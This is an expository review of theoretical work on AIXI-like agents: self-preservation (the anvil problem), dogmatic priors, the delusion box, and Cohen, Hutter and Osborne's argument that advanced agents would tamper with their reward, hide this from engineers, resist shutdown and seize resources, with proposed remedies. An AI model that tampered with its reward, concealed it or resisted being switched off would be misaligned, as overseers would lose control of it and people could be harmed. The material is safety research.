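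The commenter matheist suggested a room of AIXItls that can read each other's percepts. Cromulented had already objected that an agent doesn't learn about death by watching its twin die, because its own input continues. Matheist hoped that the shortest explanation of all the streams would apply equally to the observer and its twins, so that garbage from a crushed twin would count as a warning. The observer would still have to infer its own fate from that of its twins, whereas itaibn0's agent doesn't need this inference because the lost inputs are its own.

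A second specialist wrote that AIXI's initial probability of dying at step $t$ is about $2^{-K(t)}$, and thought suitable experience could bring this probability arbitrarily close to 1. The several-machine agent is perhaps the best candidate for such experience. The specialist thought the claim deserved a formal proof or disproof, but so far it has neither.

### Actions the agent did not choose

In a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*, Cole Wyeth reports that Hutter doesn't expect the anvil problem to matter in practice. An agent with a camera sees its own hand holding a pen and builds a model of its hardware from what it sees, except perhaps for the part that produces and stores its actions. Wyeth has since proposed a change to AIXI that deals with this part.

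AIXI's definition specifies what it does after any history it could have produced, but not after an action it would not have chosen, such as one caused by an electrode in its chip. The usual extension accepts the recorded action and continues from there. Wyeth compares this to taking over a video game from a friend who has played badly, where the friend's mistakes reveal nothing about the game's rules. An agent that treats its own corrupted actions this way learns nothing about what the electrode does.

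Wyeth's version ignores the recorded actions. At each step, the agent uses its percepts to recalculate what it would have chosen all along:

$$a^*_t\;=\;\pi_{\text{AIXI}}(a^*_1e_1\dots a^*_{t-1}e_{t-1})$$

The agent then treats these choices as its history. If the electrode changed an action, the agent sees its own good choice followed by a bad result and looks for the cause in the environment.

For example, suppose that action R earns 1 and action L earns 0, and that a magnet on the chip turns every R into an L. The engineers demonstrate this a few times, then offer the agent a bonus of 3 for keeping the magnet on for ten steps.

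| Version | Action it takes itself to have chosen under the magnet | What it learns from the reward of 0 | Expected total with the magnet | Expected total without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual extension | L | L earns nothing | 13 | 10 |
| Wyeth's version | R | R earns nothing near the magnet | 3 | 10 |

The usual agent accepts the offer because it expects to keep choosing R and earning 1 each time. Wyeth's agent declines. The actual total with the magnet is 3.

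Wyeth proves a general result of this kind. Let $f$ be the rule by which tampering converts chosen actions into actual ones, and let $\mu_f$ be the environment $\mu$ with the tampering built in. Then

$$V^{f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}}_{\mu}\;=\;V^{\pi_{\text{AIXI}}}_{\mu_f}$$

where $\pi_{\text{off}}$ is Wyeth's version and $f\circ\pi_{\text{off}}$ is the same agent with its actions corrupted. The corrupted agent does exactly as well as an ordinary AIXI would in a world where buttons sometimes do something unexpected. If the tampering is computable, AIXI can learn about it as it learns about anything else. But the result also carries over AIXI's usual limits, and an ordinary AIXI can die of its first mistake in $\mu_f$.

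The argument about anvils goes beyond the theorem. The engineers let the agent study the outside world and tamper harmlessly with its chip before they give it powerful actuators. The same physics explains the outside world and the tampering, so a hypothesis that covers both is fairly short. This hypothesis implies that dropping an anvil on the chip would permanently interfere with the agent's actions, possibly with a reward of 0 from then on. Wyeth concludes that the agent would strongly prefer not to drop the anvil, even though it can't literally believe that its choices depend on its chip.

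This assumes that somebody has built a very good physical approximation of AIXI, that its record of percepts stays intact, and that it can recalculate its past choices correctly. It also assumes that physical hypotheses get most of the weight and generalise from magnets to anvils. The dispute over halting programs depended on the same unproved assumption. Wyeth doesn't claim to have solved every problem of this kind. By 2025, Wyeth and Hutter were studying a different variant, which uses the same hypotheses to predict both its actions and its percepts.

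Wyeth also recommends pain signals, which come from sensors in the robot's body and lower its reward when it is at risk of harm. The engineers don't have to explain to the agent what its body is, because the agent can learn to avoid the signal long before it knows the cause. One argument for pain is that people who cannot feel it often injure themselves severely, which suggests that human caution depends on more than understanding danger. Wyeth thinks the signal would mainly protect the agent while it was still learning.

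Sensors work when nobody is watching, so the agent has less to gain from testing its supervisors. But as with the button, the agent learns to avoid the signal without learning what would happen after the blow. Sensors also miss dangers they weren't built to detect, such as radiation that corrupts the chip without straining the body.

### Deleting hypotheses and staging a before-life

Xia's next proposal changes the prior directly. The designer lists the percept sequences that reliably indicate imminent death, deletes every hypothesis in which a reward above the minimum follows any of them, and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. The agent then expects the minimum reward after any listed sequence, and the rest of the prior stays close to Solomonoff's.

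Rob replies that AIXI provides no way to write the list. The designer would have to work out in advance every sequence of pixels that a camera might record just before the agent dies. Even a black-and-white camera with 10 by 10 pixels can produce $2^{100}$ different images, or about $10^{30}$. A program that detects danger could replace the list, but it would detect only the dangers its programmer had thought of.

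False alarms would be worse. Suppose the agent sees a falling anvil in a film, the recogniser treats this as imminent death, and the next reward is 0.5. Every remaining hypothesis gave that reward zero probability, so the agent has no hypotheses left to update. The designer could avoid this by making the offending hypotheses a million times less probable instead of deleting them. But the agent would then recover from a false alarm by learning that the alarm is unreliable.

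Xia also suggests starting the agent's life in a simulated hell, before it has a body, so that it gives more weight to the hypothesis that losing its body will send it back there. This partly avoids Rob's complaint that death resembles nothing in the agent's experience. If hell has a reward of 0, the same margin applies as for a halting program. The agent leaves the anvil alone even if the hypothesis that it will return to hell is four bits longer than a rival hypothesis that hell occurred only at the start.

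Rob argues that the false belief would either spread or disappear. If hell is so terrifying that the agent never risks testing the belief, the fear may extend to other things. For example, an agent that identifies hell with having no body might fight off an engineer who wants to detach its arm for repair. If the fear doesn't spread, the agent will investigate and learn that the engineers once kept it in a special chamber that has nothing to do with anvils. Xia replies that the fear matters more than the reason for it. This is true of anvils in the laboratory, but in unfamiliar situations the agent's behaviour will depend on exactly what it thinks leads to hell.

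### Choosing a prior that makes the agent cautious

A designer could skip the staged hell and give enough initial weight to the hypothesis that dropping an anvil brings a reward of 0 forever. The agent would then never drop an anvil, so it would never get evidence against the hypothesis. The same method could make the agent avoid dropping feathers, even though they are harmless.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter show how far this can go. They assume rewards between 0 and 1 and take any computable policy $\pi$, any universal mixture $\xi$ and a small number $\varepsilon$. They then define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, but gives a reward of 0 for ever after the first departure. The "dogmatic prior" combines the two:

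$$\xi'\;=\;\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This is still a universal mixture, because $\xi$ gives every hypothesis some weight. While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts predict the same percepts, so their relative weights don't change and the share of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.

With $\varepsilon=0.05$, this share is about 95 per cent. Departing from $\pi$ earns nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 per step on average under $\xi$, so it is worth at most $0.05/1.05$, or about 0.048. Following $\pi$ has the same value under both. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ after any history where the value of $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above 0.05, even if another policy would be far better under $\xi$ alone.

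If $\pi$ is to do science and leave the anvil on its shelf, the agent expects 0.5 per step and follows it. But $\pi$ could also be to do science for a while and then drop the anvil. Under an immortalist mixture, dropping it is worth 53 over 100 steps, or 0.53 per step, so the agent drops the anvil because it expects hell if it refuses. Leike and Hutter show that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one for the agent's whole life.

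For any safe computable policy, there is therefore a prior that makes AIXI follow it. But the designer must already know the policy to construct this prior, and could run the policy directly instead. Leike and Hutter also show that the prior can keep AIXI's value within any chosen margin of the policy's value in every environment, so the designer gains almost nothing from AIXI's ability to learn.

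The dogmatic agent does badly in unfamiliar situations. If $\pi$ says to stay in the laboratory and the laboratory catches fire, the agent stays until its expected reward for staying under $\xi$ is almost zero. If a fault makes the agent depart from $\pi$ and its next reward is positive, $\nu$ loses all its weight, because it assigned that reward probability zero. The agent then loses its fear of anvils along with its other fears, even though the departure was harmless. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), gives every environment its own twin that punishes departures, but a single unpunished departure refutes all the twins too.

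Less extreme priors can also fail. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports experiments in which agents chose repeatedly between options, and the high-reward option could be a trap. Bayesian agents whose prior badly underestimated the danger kept choosing the trapped option and had high rates of catastrophe. Another agent assigned no probability to whether its world was safe or risky and chose the action with the best worst case. This agent didn't depend on a correct prior about the danger, but in a relatively safe setting it lost substantially more reward than the Bayesian agents did.

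## Testing whether the agent values its inputs more than the world

The remedies in the previous section aim to stop the agent destroying itself. None of them gives it a reason to leave its reward circuit alone, so an agent that has learned to fear anvils may still seize the circuit. The argument that it will do so runs as follows:

1. Reward reaches the agent as part of a percept, so it is an input like any other.
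2. In learning to predict this input, the agent learns what physically produces it, such as a sensor, a wire or a person pressing a button.
3. If the agent controls the producer, it can set the input to whatever the intended task would have paid, or higher. Once in control, it need never score worse than it would by working.
4. The decision rule compares only scores, so the agent takes control unless getting it costs more than it gains.

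Whether AIXI discovers the producer and can reach it depends on its evidence and its surroundings.

The cost of getting control is often just a delay. Suppose that honest work pays 0.6 per step, while a device for rewriting inputs pays nothing for $k$ steps and then 1 per step for ever. With a discount of 0.99, each step counts 1 per cent less than the one before, and the two options are worth

$$\frac{0.6}{1-0.99}=60\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{0.99^k}{1-0.99}=100\times0.99^k$$

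The device is worth 60.5 at $k=50$ and 59.9 at $k=51$, so the agent chooses the device if setting it up takes no more than 50 steps. A more patient agent accepts a longer delay.

| Discount | Longest delay if work pays 0.6 | Longest delay if work pays 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 steps | 0 steps |
| 0.99 | 50 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 510 steps | 105 steps |

Giving the agent a higher reward for honest work makes the device less attractive. But if the designer gives close to the maximum reward for ordinary work, they can add little for better work.

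### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), formalise such a device as the delusion box. They split the environment into an inner environment, which stands for the world, and a box between that world and the agent. Each action has two parts, $a_t=\langle d_t,a^e_t\rangle$. The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ with an observation $o^e_t$. The box runs the program $d_t$, which the agent wrote, and the agent receives

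$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read the box's program, so using the box has no direct effect on the world.

Ring and Orseau compare four agents that plan in the same way but have different utility functions.

| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising | The reward in its latest observation | Sets the reward to 1 |
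| Goal-seeking | Observations that satisfy a goal, the sooner the better | Displays those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Displays a predictable sequence |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Avoids constant use |

**The reward-maximising agent.** Let $P$ be the agent's credence that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be its expected reward per step without the box if the box exists. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, because even in a world with no box the reward cannot exceed 1. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

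$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

For $\bar r=0.6$, this is about 71 per cent. The bound favours honest work because it assumes that such work yields a perfect reward if there is no box. If work yields a reward of 0.6 whether or not there is a box, the threshold is at most 60 per cent.

The goal-seeking agent can achieve its goal only once, and each step of delay halves the value of doing so. Suppose the goal is to build a bridge, and the agent counts it as achieved when its camera has shown the finished bridge for three steps. Building the bridge takes ten steps, but the box can display the pictures in three. The box is then worth at least $P\cdot2^{-3}$ and building is worth at most $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box if $P$ is above $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8 per cent. This argument holds only if the box is quicker than building. If building took only three steps, the agent would have no reason to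 prefer the pictures.

**The prediction-seeking agent.** Each wrong prediction rules out environments that held at least half the remaining weight. An agent that starts with a weight of $2^{-1000}$ on the true environment may therefore make about 1,000 errors before it learns which environment it is in. If the environments with a box have a combined starting weight of $2^{-10}$, about ten errors are enough to learn that there is a box. The agent can then make the box print zeros forever and predict them perfectly.

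The **knowledge-seeking agent** tries to minimise the total prior weight of the environments that still fit its history. Suppose there are eight equally likely environments, each with a box but a different world behind it. If the box prints zeros in all eight, using it rules none of them out. Three observations of the world that each rule out half of the remaining environments would leave only one. The agent may still use the box occasionally, perhaps to find out whether it works, but constant use would stop it from learning anything else.

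Ring and Orseau conclude that only the knowledge-seeking agent is interested in its environment, and that it may be the best basis for general artificial intelligence. The first claim needs qualifying, because this agent's utility depends only on its prior and its history, so it has preference solipsism as much as the other three. It avoids the delusion box because it values surprising inputs and cannot surprise itself with the output of a program it wrote. Wyeth and Hutter likewise describe Orseau's later knowledge-seeking agents as having an intrinsic desire for surprise.

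The same desire could lead the agent to another shortcut, watching coin tosses for ever without learning anything useful. Its hypotheses are deterministic programs, so each toss of a fair coin rules out hypotheses with about half of the remaining weight. The agent's behaviour shows that an agent can value only its inputs and still have to deal with the world to get them. But a designer needs more than that, and this agent has no reason to do a job for anybody.

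### How much Ring and Orseau prove

Ring and Orseau present their results as statements supported by arguments, not as theorems, and some of the arguments are stronger than others. The inequalities for the reward-maximising and goal-seeking agents come close to proofs, but they apply only once the agent believes strongly enough in the box, and the paper assumes that exploration has already produced this belief. The argument about prediction relies on an approximate count of errors.

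The claim about the knowledge-seeking agent is based only on an optimal version that already knows the true environment, although it still calculates its utility from the original prior. Ring and Orseau expect the version that must learn the environment to converge to the same behaviour, but they do not prove it. This expectation needs support because AIXI can keep a bad prior indefinitely.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program, which gives the agent something to lose. In a special case, a reward-maximising agent's program is either intact or replaced by a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. The agent can set its reward to 1 while its program is intact, but the reward is 0 after the replacement. Because reward and an intact program always go together, the optimal agent behaves exactly like one whose only aim is to preserve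 its program. The equivalence holds for this special case, and they argue from it that real reward-maximising agents could behave the same way under reasonable conditions.

An agent that uses the box to satisfy a goal with false pictures, or to predict perfectly, has to replace its observations, and then it can't see threats coming. A goal-seeking agent might first make itself safe by hiding, removing threats or negotiating, and use the box afterwards. The reward-maximising agent can change its reward and leave the rest of its observation alone, so it can watch for danger while it uses the box. The knowledge-seeking agent also has to protect its program, but an intact program doesn't guarantee new information, so its aim doesn't reduce to survival.

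### Two hypotheses about what reward tracks

The delusion box setup assumes that the agent knows about the box. In *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne try to show how an agent would find such a shortcut by itself. Cohen explains the argument in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

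He starts with a magic box, unrelated to Ring and Orseau's, that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. This removes the problem of measuring what people want. A camera films the display, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen:

- The distal model predicts that reward equals the number on the display.
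- The proximal model predicts that reward equals the number the camera sees.

The agent can separate the two models by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward follows the number on the paper, which refutes the distal model. The agent is right to reject that model, because its reward does come through the camera. From then on, it has reason to control what the camera sees, whatever happens to the world.

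The cost of the test depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the display stays at 0.6, the agent counts the next $n$ steps equally, and placing a paper marked 1 costs it one step with no reward. If the proximal model is right, it then receives 1 per step. Otherwise it goes on receiving 0.6. With credence $p$ in the proximal model, the test is worthwhile if

$$(n-1)\bigl(p+0.6(1-p)\bigr)>0.6\,n,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{1.5}{n-1}$$

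No credence is enough for an agent that counts only two steps. An agent that counts five steps needs a credence above 37.5 per cent, and one that counts 100 needs about 1.5 per cent.

### The six assumptions

In the interview, Cohen gives six assumptions for the argument:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
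3. It does not start out regarding the distal model as far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments that separate the models cost it little.
5. If the agent has a rich enough set of actions, some course of action probably lets it take lasting control of its reward.
6. It can probably beat less capable opponents in a contest that it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions lead to the test with the paper, and the last two lead to the danger for people. AIXI by definition takes full account of the value of information when it plans, and its hypotheses include every computable account of its reward. Whether the assumption about plausibility holds depends on AIXI's prior. Cohen gives a chess program as an example where it fails. The hypothesis that winning brings reward is far simpler than one that describes a planet, a computer on it and a way to interfere with that computer.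 A program that only plays chess would therefore never test the second hypothesis.

An agent that works in the world has to model computers and cameras anyway, so Cohen thinks the proximal model adds little complexity. For AIXI, this model might be the shorter one if the camera image is also part of its observation. A program that already reproduces the image could read the reward from it, without a separate rule for finding the display.

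If the proximal model is $c$ bits longer and these are the only two hypotheses, its share is $1/(1+2^c)$. In the example, the agent tests it if $n-1$ is greater than $1.5\,(1+2^c)$. Each extra bit roughly doubles the horizon required, from about 1,500 steps for 10 extra bits to about 1.6 million for 20. A bias in the prior that protects against an agent with short-term aims may therefore fail against one that plans much further ahead.

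A dogmatic prior under which any tampering leads to a reward of 0 forever would also prevent the test, but only until something accidentally blocked the camera and the agent then received a normal reward.

### Why the agent would guard its reward

Cohen's argument continues after the agent has learned to control the camera. A careless agent would attract attention, and the engineers would turn it off. Suppose that tampering pays 1 per step immediately, but after each step the engineers switch the agent off with probability $h$. If an end is worth 0 and the discount is 0.99, tampering is worth

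$$\frac{1}{1-0.99(1-h)}$$

This exceeds the 60 available from honest work only if $h$ is below about 0.7 per cent, so the agent has reason to hide its tampering or to wait until nobody can stop it. An immortalist agent has no such reason and may tamper openly.

Once in control, the agent can always make its reward a little safer. Cohen told Hear This Idea that an agent would take actions that raised the probability of maximum reward over the next million years from $1-10^{-6}$ to $1-10^{-7}$. Building a defence against comets might be one such action. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains that this would make the agent compete with people for energy, including the energy they need to grow food. An article republished by The Decoder concludes that humanity would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this type.

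The decision rule implies that the agent will use the resources if nothing else gives more reward and using the energy carries no penalty. The assumption that it can take control is easier to dispute. One interviewer objected that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed. Cohen agreed that it is hard, and he treats it as likely, but not certain, that a successful plan is possible.

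The interviewers also asked whether the trouble comes from the proximal model or just from the agent's wish to prevent interference. Cohen granted that an agent convinced of the distal model might seek power too. If the display were perfect, though, the agent would use that power to make the world better, since nothing else would raise the number displayed. If the reward instead came from a person's satisfaction, taking over the world might lower the reward. Valuing the world rather than the input can therefore make an agent's power-seeking less harmful, but doesn't eliminate it.

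### Objections and replies

An agent could bypass the camera and rewrite the memory cell that holds its reward, which seems easier than taking over the world. Cohen replied that changing the cell does not protect it. The engineers could restore the cell or shut the machine down, so the agent would still have to stop them to keep its reward.

A second suggestion was to obstruct the camera during training and press a button to mark those rewards as false. The agent would then never see the proximal model confirmed. But it could adopt a slightly longer version of that model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless somebody presses the button. Cohen thought enough such complications might make the proximal model too implausible to test, and wanted researchers to look into it. By the calculation above, they would have to add many bits to protect against a patient agent.

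Short horizons are a more direct remedy, because they leave the agent less to gain from an experiment relative to the reward it gives up by running it. Cohen finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world to improve the next hour's reward, but he warns that it might break the clock that ends the hour. He proposes sealing the agent in a room with a human operator and letting it communicate only through text. The agent counts only rewards from before the door opens, and a suspected leak ends the session early. It can learn from earlier sessions without caring about later ones. It might still persuade the operator to reward false answers, but it would have no reason to plan for anything outside the room.

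Cohen also proposes a pessimistic agent, which judges each course of action by the worst outcome that any of its plausible models predicts and asks a mentor to act when every option looks bad. A new way of getting reward would usually look bad under at least one of these models. The agent resembles the pessimistic variant of AIXI that one of Bensinger's specialists suggested.

The same ambiguity arises when an agent learns from human behaviour instead of reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches people act, infers their goals and pursues them. It could infer that people acted to bring about good outcomes, or that they acted so that a machine would record human-like behaviour. An agent that believed the second hypothesis would again have reason to seize the machine. Cohen thinks this hypothesis may be less plausible from the start than its counterpart in the reward case.

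He also doesn't trust other advanced AIs to guard against the agent. If they would also seize their rewards, the agent could offer them maximum reward forever in return for not interfering. But a guard could refuse if it had different values or expected the agent to break its promise.

The most general objection is that trained agents need not aim at reward at all. Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning will not produce agents that value their reward signal above all. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes this passage and largely accepts it. On this view, reward shapes an agent's thinking during training without becoming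 its goal. A later note to Turner's essay limits its claims to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly without a learned model of the environment.

AIXI is outside that limit, and its decision rule makes it a reward optimizer without any training. The objection matters for generalizing from AIXI to other systems.

Cohen also addresses those systems in a written comment, claiming that sufficiently advanced agents must test several hypotheses about what leads to reinforcement, or they will fail at certain tasks. In the interview, he gives the example of an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent has to treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what it should do, and it can interfere with that observation. Similarly, a chatbot that treats "perfect, that's great" as evidence of what it should do could interfere with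 its microphone. The argument holds for agents that must learn new goals while they act. It is weaker for an agent whose training gave it a fixed goal, though Cohen expects such an agent to be less capable when the goal turns out to be wrong.

Evolution may be a counterexample because it selected people for the number of their descendants, yet few people pursue that as their goal. Cohen answers that evolution is slow and acts only on lives that people actually lead. It has had little time to adapt people to sperm banks, for instance. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test behaviour in imagined situations and correct it sooner. Cohen's argument makes the human case a weak guide to future algorithms, but it does not show that those algorithms will produce agents that aim at reward.

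### Rational seizure and addiction

The word "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's fiction, where it means a form of brain stimulation that acts like an intense drug addiction. The idea is based on experiments from the 1950s. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* cites work on rats by Olds and Milner (1954), which was among them.

Bensinger distinguishes irrational wireheaders, who stimulate themselves because they lack self-control, from rational ones like AIXI, for which seizing the reward is the best plan. He suggests calling the human case pleasure addiction or pathological hedonism. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues accordingly ask in *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021) when tampering becomes an instrumental goal, one that an agent pursues as a means to something else.

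Changing the agent's patience affects the two cases in opposite ways. Suppose a drug gives a reward of 1 per step for five steps, then 0.2 per step because it damages the user's health. The reward device gives nothing for five steps, then 1 per step.

| Discount | Honest work at 0.6 | Drug | Reward device |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.95 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 60 | 23.9 | 95.1 |

The patient agent refuses the drug but seizes the device, while the impatient agent does the opposite. Addiction involves more than impatience, but to the extent that impatience explains it, better planning helps the addict, whereas it makes the reward-seizing agent more dangerous.

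The two also differ in what they can do afterwards. The University of Oxford compares an agent that has glued a photograph of a smiling person over its camera to a heroin addict, but notes that the agent would not be cognitively impaired. It could keep planning and might eliminate anyone likely to remove the photograph. In Ring and Orseau's comparison, the goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents are closer to human drug users, because the box blinds them to the world. An engineer who expects the reward-maximising agent to become similarly helpless will underestimate it.

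## Defining value over the world in place of the inputs

An agent that scores its inputs has reason to take control of whatever produces them. To give it a different aim, the designer has to change what the utility function is defined over. The main candidates are the agent's whole history, the hidden states of a model it has learned, and the program that generates its percepts.

Suppose a vault holds a diamond, a camera films it, and the designer wants the diamond to be there at the end of the day. If the agent guards the vault, the diamond stays with probability 0.9, and if the diamond is gone, the camera shows an empty shelf. The agent can instead switch on a delusion box, which rewrites its inputs to show a picture of the diamond. This leaves the vault unguarded, and the diamond stays with probability 0.2. An agent that gets a reward of 1 if the final image shows a diamond values guarding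 at 0.9 and the box at 1, so it chooses the box.

### Scoring whole histories

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, replaces the reward with a utility function that the agent applies to its own history. The value of a policy $\pi$ for such an observation-utility agent is

$$V^\pi\;=\;\sum_h P^\pi(h)\,U(h)$$

where $h$ runs over the complete histories up to the horizon and $P^\pi(h)$ is the probability of $h$ under the policy. AIXI is the special case in which $U$ adds up the rewards. A LessWrong author writing as Anja made the same change to AIXI in *Universal agents and utility functions*. She compared AIXI's rewards to bars on a screen, which the agent wants as high as possible and cannot connect to any pattern in the environment.

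This agent has no reward circuit to seize, but it can still fool its camera. If $U$ is 1 whenever the final image shows a diamond, switching on the box is again worth 1. The history also contains the agent's actions, so the designer can set $U$ to 0 whenever the agent switches on the box. The agent then looks for a trick that $U$ does not cover, such as taping a photograph over the lens. Alex Mennen (2012) makes this objection to Anja's version in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, arguing that the agent would exploit any flaw in the instructions against tampering, so they would have to be perfect.

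Wyeth and Hutter's general utilities belong to the same family. Wyeth and Hutter drop the reward signal because they want a theory of agents with many possible goals, and because a user may want to specify an agent's goals separately from the rest of its design. The environment then only has to produce observations. But the utility function is still defined over histories, because each hypothesis is a semimeasure, which only gives probabilities for percepts. It has no hidden state in which a diamond could be present or absent.

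### Learning the utility function from evidence

A designer who can't write down $U$ might let the agent learn it. Dewey's value learner has a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule for what counts as evidence about them:

$$V^\pi\;=\;\sum_h P^\pi(h)\sum_U P(U\mid h)\,U(h)$$

The factor $P(U\mid h)$ is the probability that $U$ is the right function, given the history $h$. *Value learners and wireheading* describes this as a mutable value system. The agent uses a fixed rule to update its estimate of its values with experience.

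The designer must supply the candidates and the rule, and a mistake in the rule gives the agent something new to exploit. Suppose the owner wants the diamond either kept or sold, with equal probability. The agent can keep it with probability 0.9 and can find a buyer with probability 0.5. If it asks the owner and does as she says, the expected value is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. It could also ask a leading question that always gets the answer "keep". If the rule takes every answer at face value, the leading question is worth 0.9, so the agent prefers it to asking honestly. The agent asks honestly if the rule treats the forced answer as no evidence, because the odds then stay even and keeping the diamond is worth only 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45.

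In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) studies this kind of steering, in which an agent's present values influence what it learns to value. He establishes when this is a problem for some types of agent and gives an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids it entirely.

The delusion box poses the same difficulty, because the owner's answers reach the agent as percepts. The box can display both a picture of the diamond and the owner saying "keep". The agent rejects the box only if its rule discounts evidence that the agent made up and the candidate functions assign no value to the picture.

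In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) keep the reward signal but have the agent treat it as evidence about a utility function. They remove the agent's incentive to tamper with the signal by restricting its actions. The restriction is defined only in terms of the agent's beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as tampering.

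A one-step version shows how such a restriction can work. Let $B(s\mid a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$ of the world, and $B(r\mid s)$ the probability that the sensor then reports reward $r$. Let $C(u)$ be the agent's credence in the utility function $u$. If the agent assumes that the sensor reports $u(s)$ correctly, it values an action at

$$V(a)\;=\;\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

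Suppose that guarding always works and that there are two candidates. The first has credence 0.8 and assigns 1 to guarding and 0 to a displayed picture. The second has credence 0.2 and reverses these values. The agent expects guarding to bring a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, so guarding is worth 0.8. The box makes the sensor report 1 for certain. Because the agent assumes the sensor is correct, it takes this report as proof that the owner wanted a picture all along, so the box is worth 1.

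The restriction permits an action only if the sensor's expected behaviour matches what the candidate functions predict, in every state to which the action might lead:

$$B(r\mid s)\;=\;C(r\mid s)\;=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

Guarding passes, since both sides give a reward of 1 a probability of 0.8. The box fails, because the sensor will report 1 with certainty and the candidates give this report a probability of only 0.2. For permitted actions, the sum over $r$ reduces to $C(u)$ and the value becomes

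$$V(a)\;=\;\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The agent's value no longer depends on the reported reward, so it has nothing to gain by controlling that reward. It still learns from the rewards it receives, but it cannot expect to improve its score by choosing what to learn. A box that reported 1 a fifth of the time would pass the test, but using it would be worth only 0.2.

An exact match is a demanding condition. If the sensor missed one reward in 20, guarding would bring a reported 1 with probability 0.76 instead of 0.8, and would also fail this condition. The designer would have to describe the fault in $C$, and must in any case supply credences over utility functions and the states these functions evaluate. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* lists open problems with a related method, in which a system learns values from labelled examples. If every example marked "good" contains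 both a diamond and an image of one, the labels don't determine which one is valuable.

### Scoring the states of a learned model

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) started from how he cared about his dogs. He could not see them, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and so judged them to be reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, which he had inferred from earlier observations. A film would change what he saw but not this model, because he knew the film was make-believe.

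His agent works in two stages. It first finds the most probable model of its history,

$$\lambda(h)\;=\;\arg\max_q\,P(h\mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

where $\rho(q)$ is the prior probability of model $q$ and $P(h\mid q)$ is the probability that $q$ gives to the history. The models are stochastic programs with hidden states. The agent then averages utility over the sequences $z$ of hidden states that might lie behind the history:

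$$u(h)\;=\;\sum_z P(z\mid h,\lambda(h))\;u_{\lambda(h)}(h,z)$$

In the vault example, a suitable model includes a variable for whether the diamond is present. The agent's history includes its own actions, so under this model the picture comes from the box, and the probability that the diamond is still there is 0.2. The agent therefore prefers to guard the diamond.

The designer can't refer by name to a variable in the agent's model, because the agent hasn't learned the model yet. Hibbard proposes that the designer write a specification, such as a text, an image or a recording, and that an algorithm match it to some structure in the learned model. His example is a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent also needs a separate training utility, which makes it explore until its model is good enough. If nothing in the model matches the specification, the agent fails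 or keeps searching. Hibbard concedes that the method can't work in a completely unknown environment, but he expects designers to know enough about the physical world for it to work there.

He tests the idea on two small environments. The first has three hidden bits, $s$, $r$ and $v$. At each step, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is 1 if the previous $r$ and $v$ differed and 0 if they were equal, except that this result flips with probability 0.01. The agent sees $s$ and $v$ unless it uses the box. It gets a utility of 1 when one of its action bits equals $r$, "the environment variable that is not observed".

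An agent that keeps looking can always match $r$, which repeats the value of $s$ that it saw a step earlier. If it leaves the box on, it has to calculate $r$ from old observations, and the random flips accumulate. Its chance of being right is about 96 per cent after 7 blind steps and 72 per cent after 70, and approaches 50 per cent as the blind steps continue. The agent therefore leaves the box off. Hibbard also argues that the agent would find the correct model. He used a program to check 1,458 combinations of simple rules and starting values, and only the true rules reproduced the observed pattern.

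In the second environment, the agent has to predict a single bit that can change, at random, only every fourth step. An agent that watches the bit is right on three steps out of four and guesses on the other, so it averages 0.875. With the box on, the average falls to 0.5.

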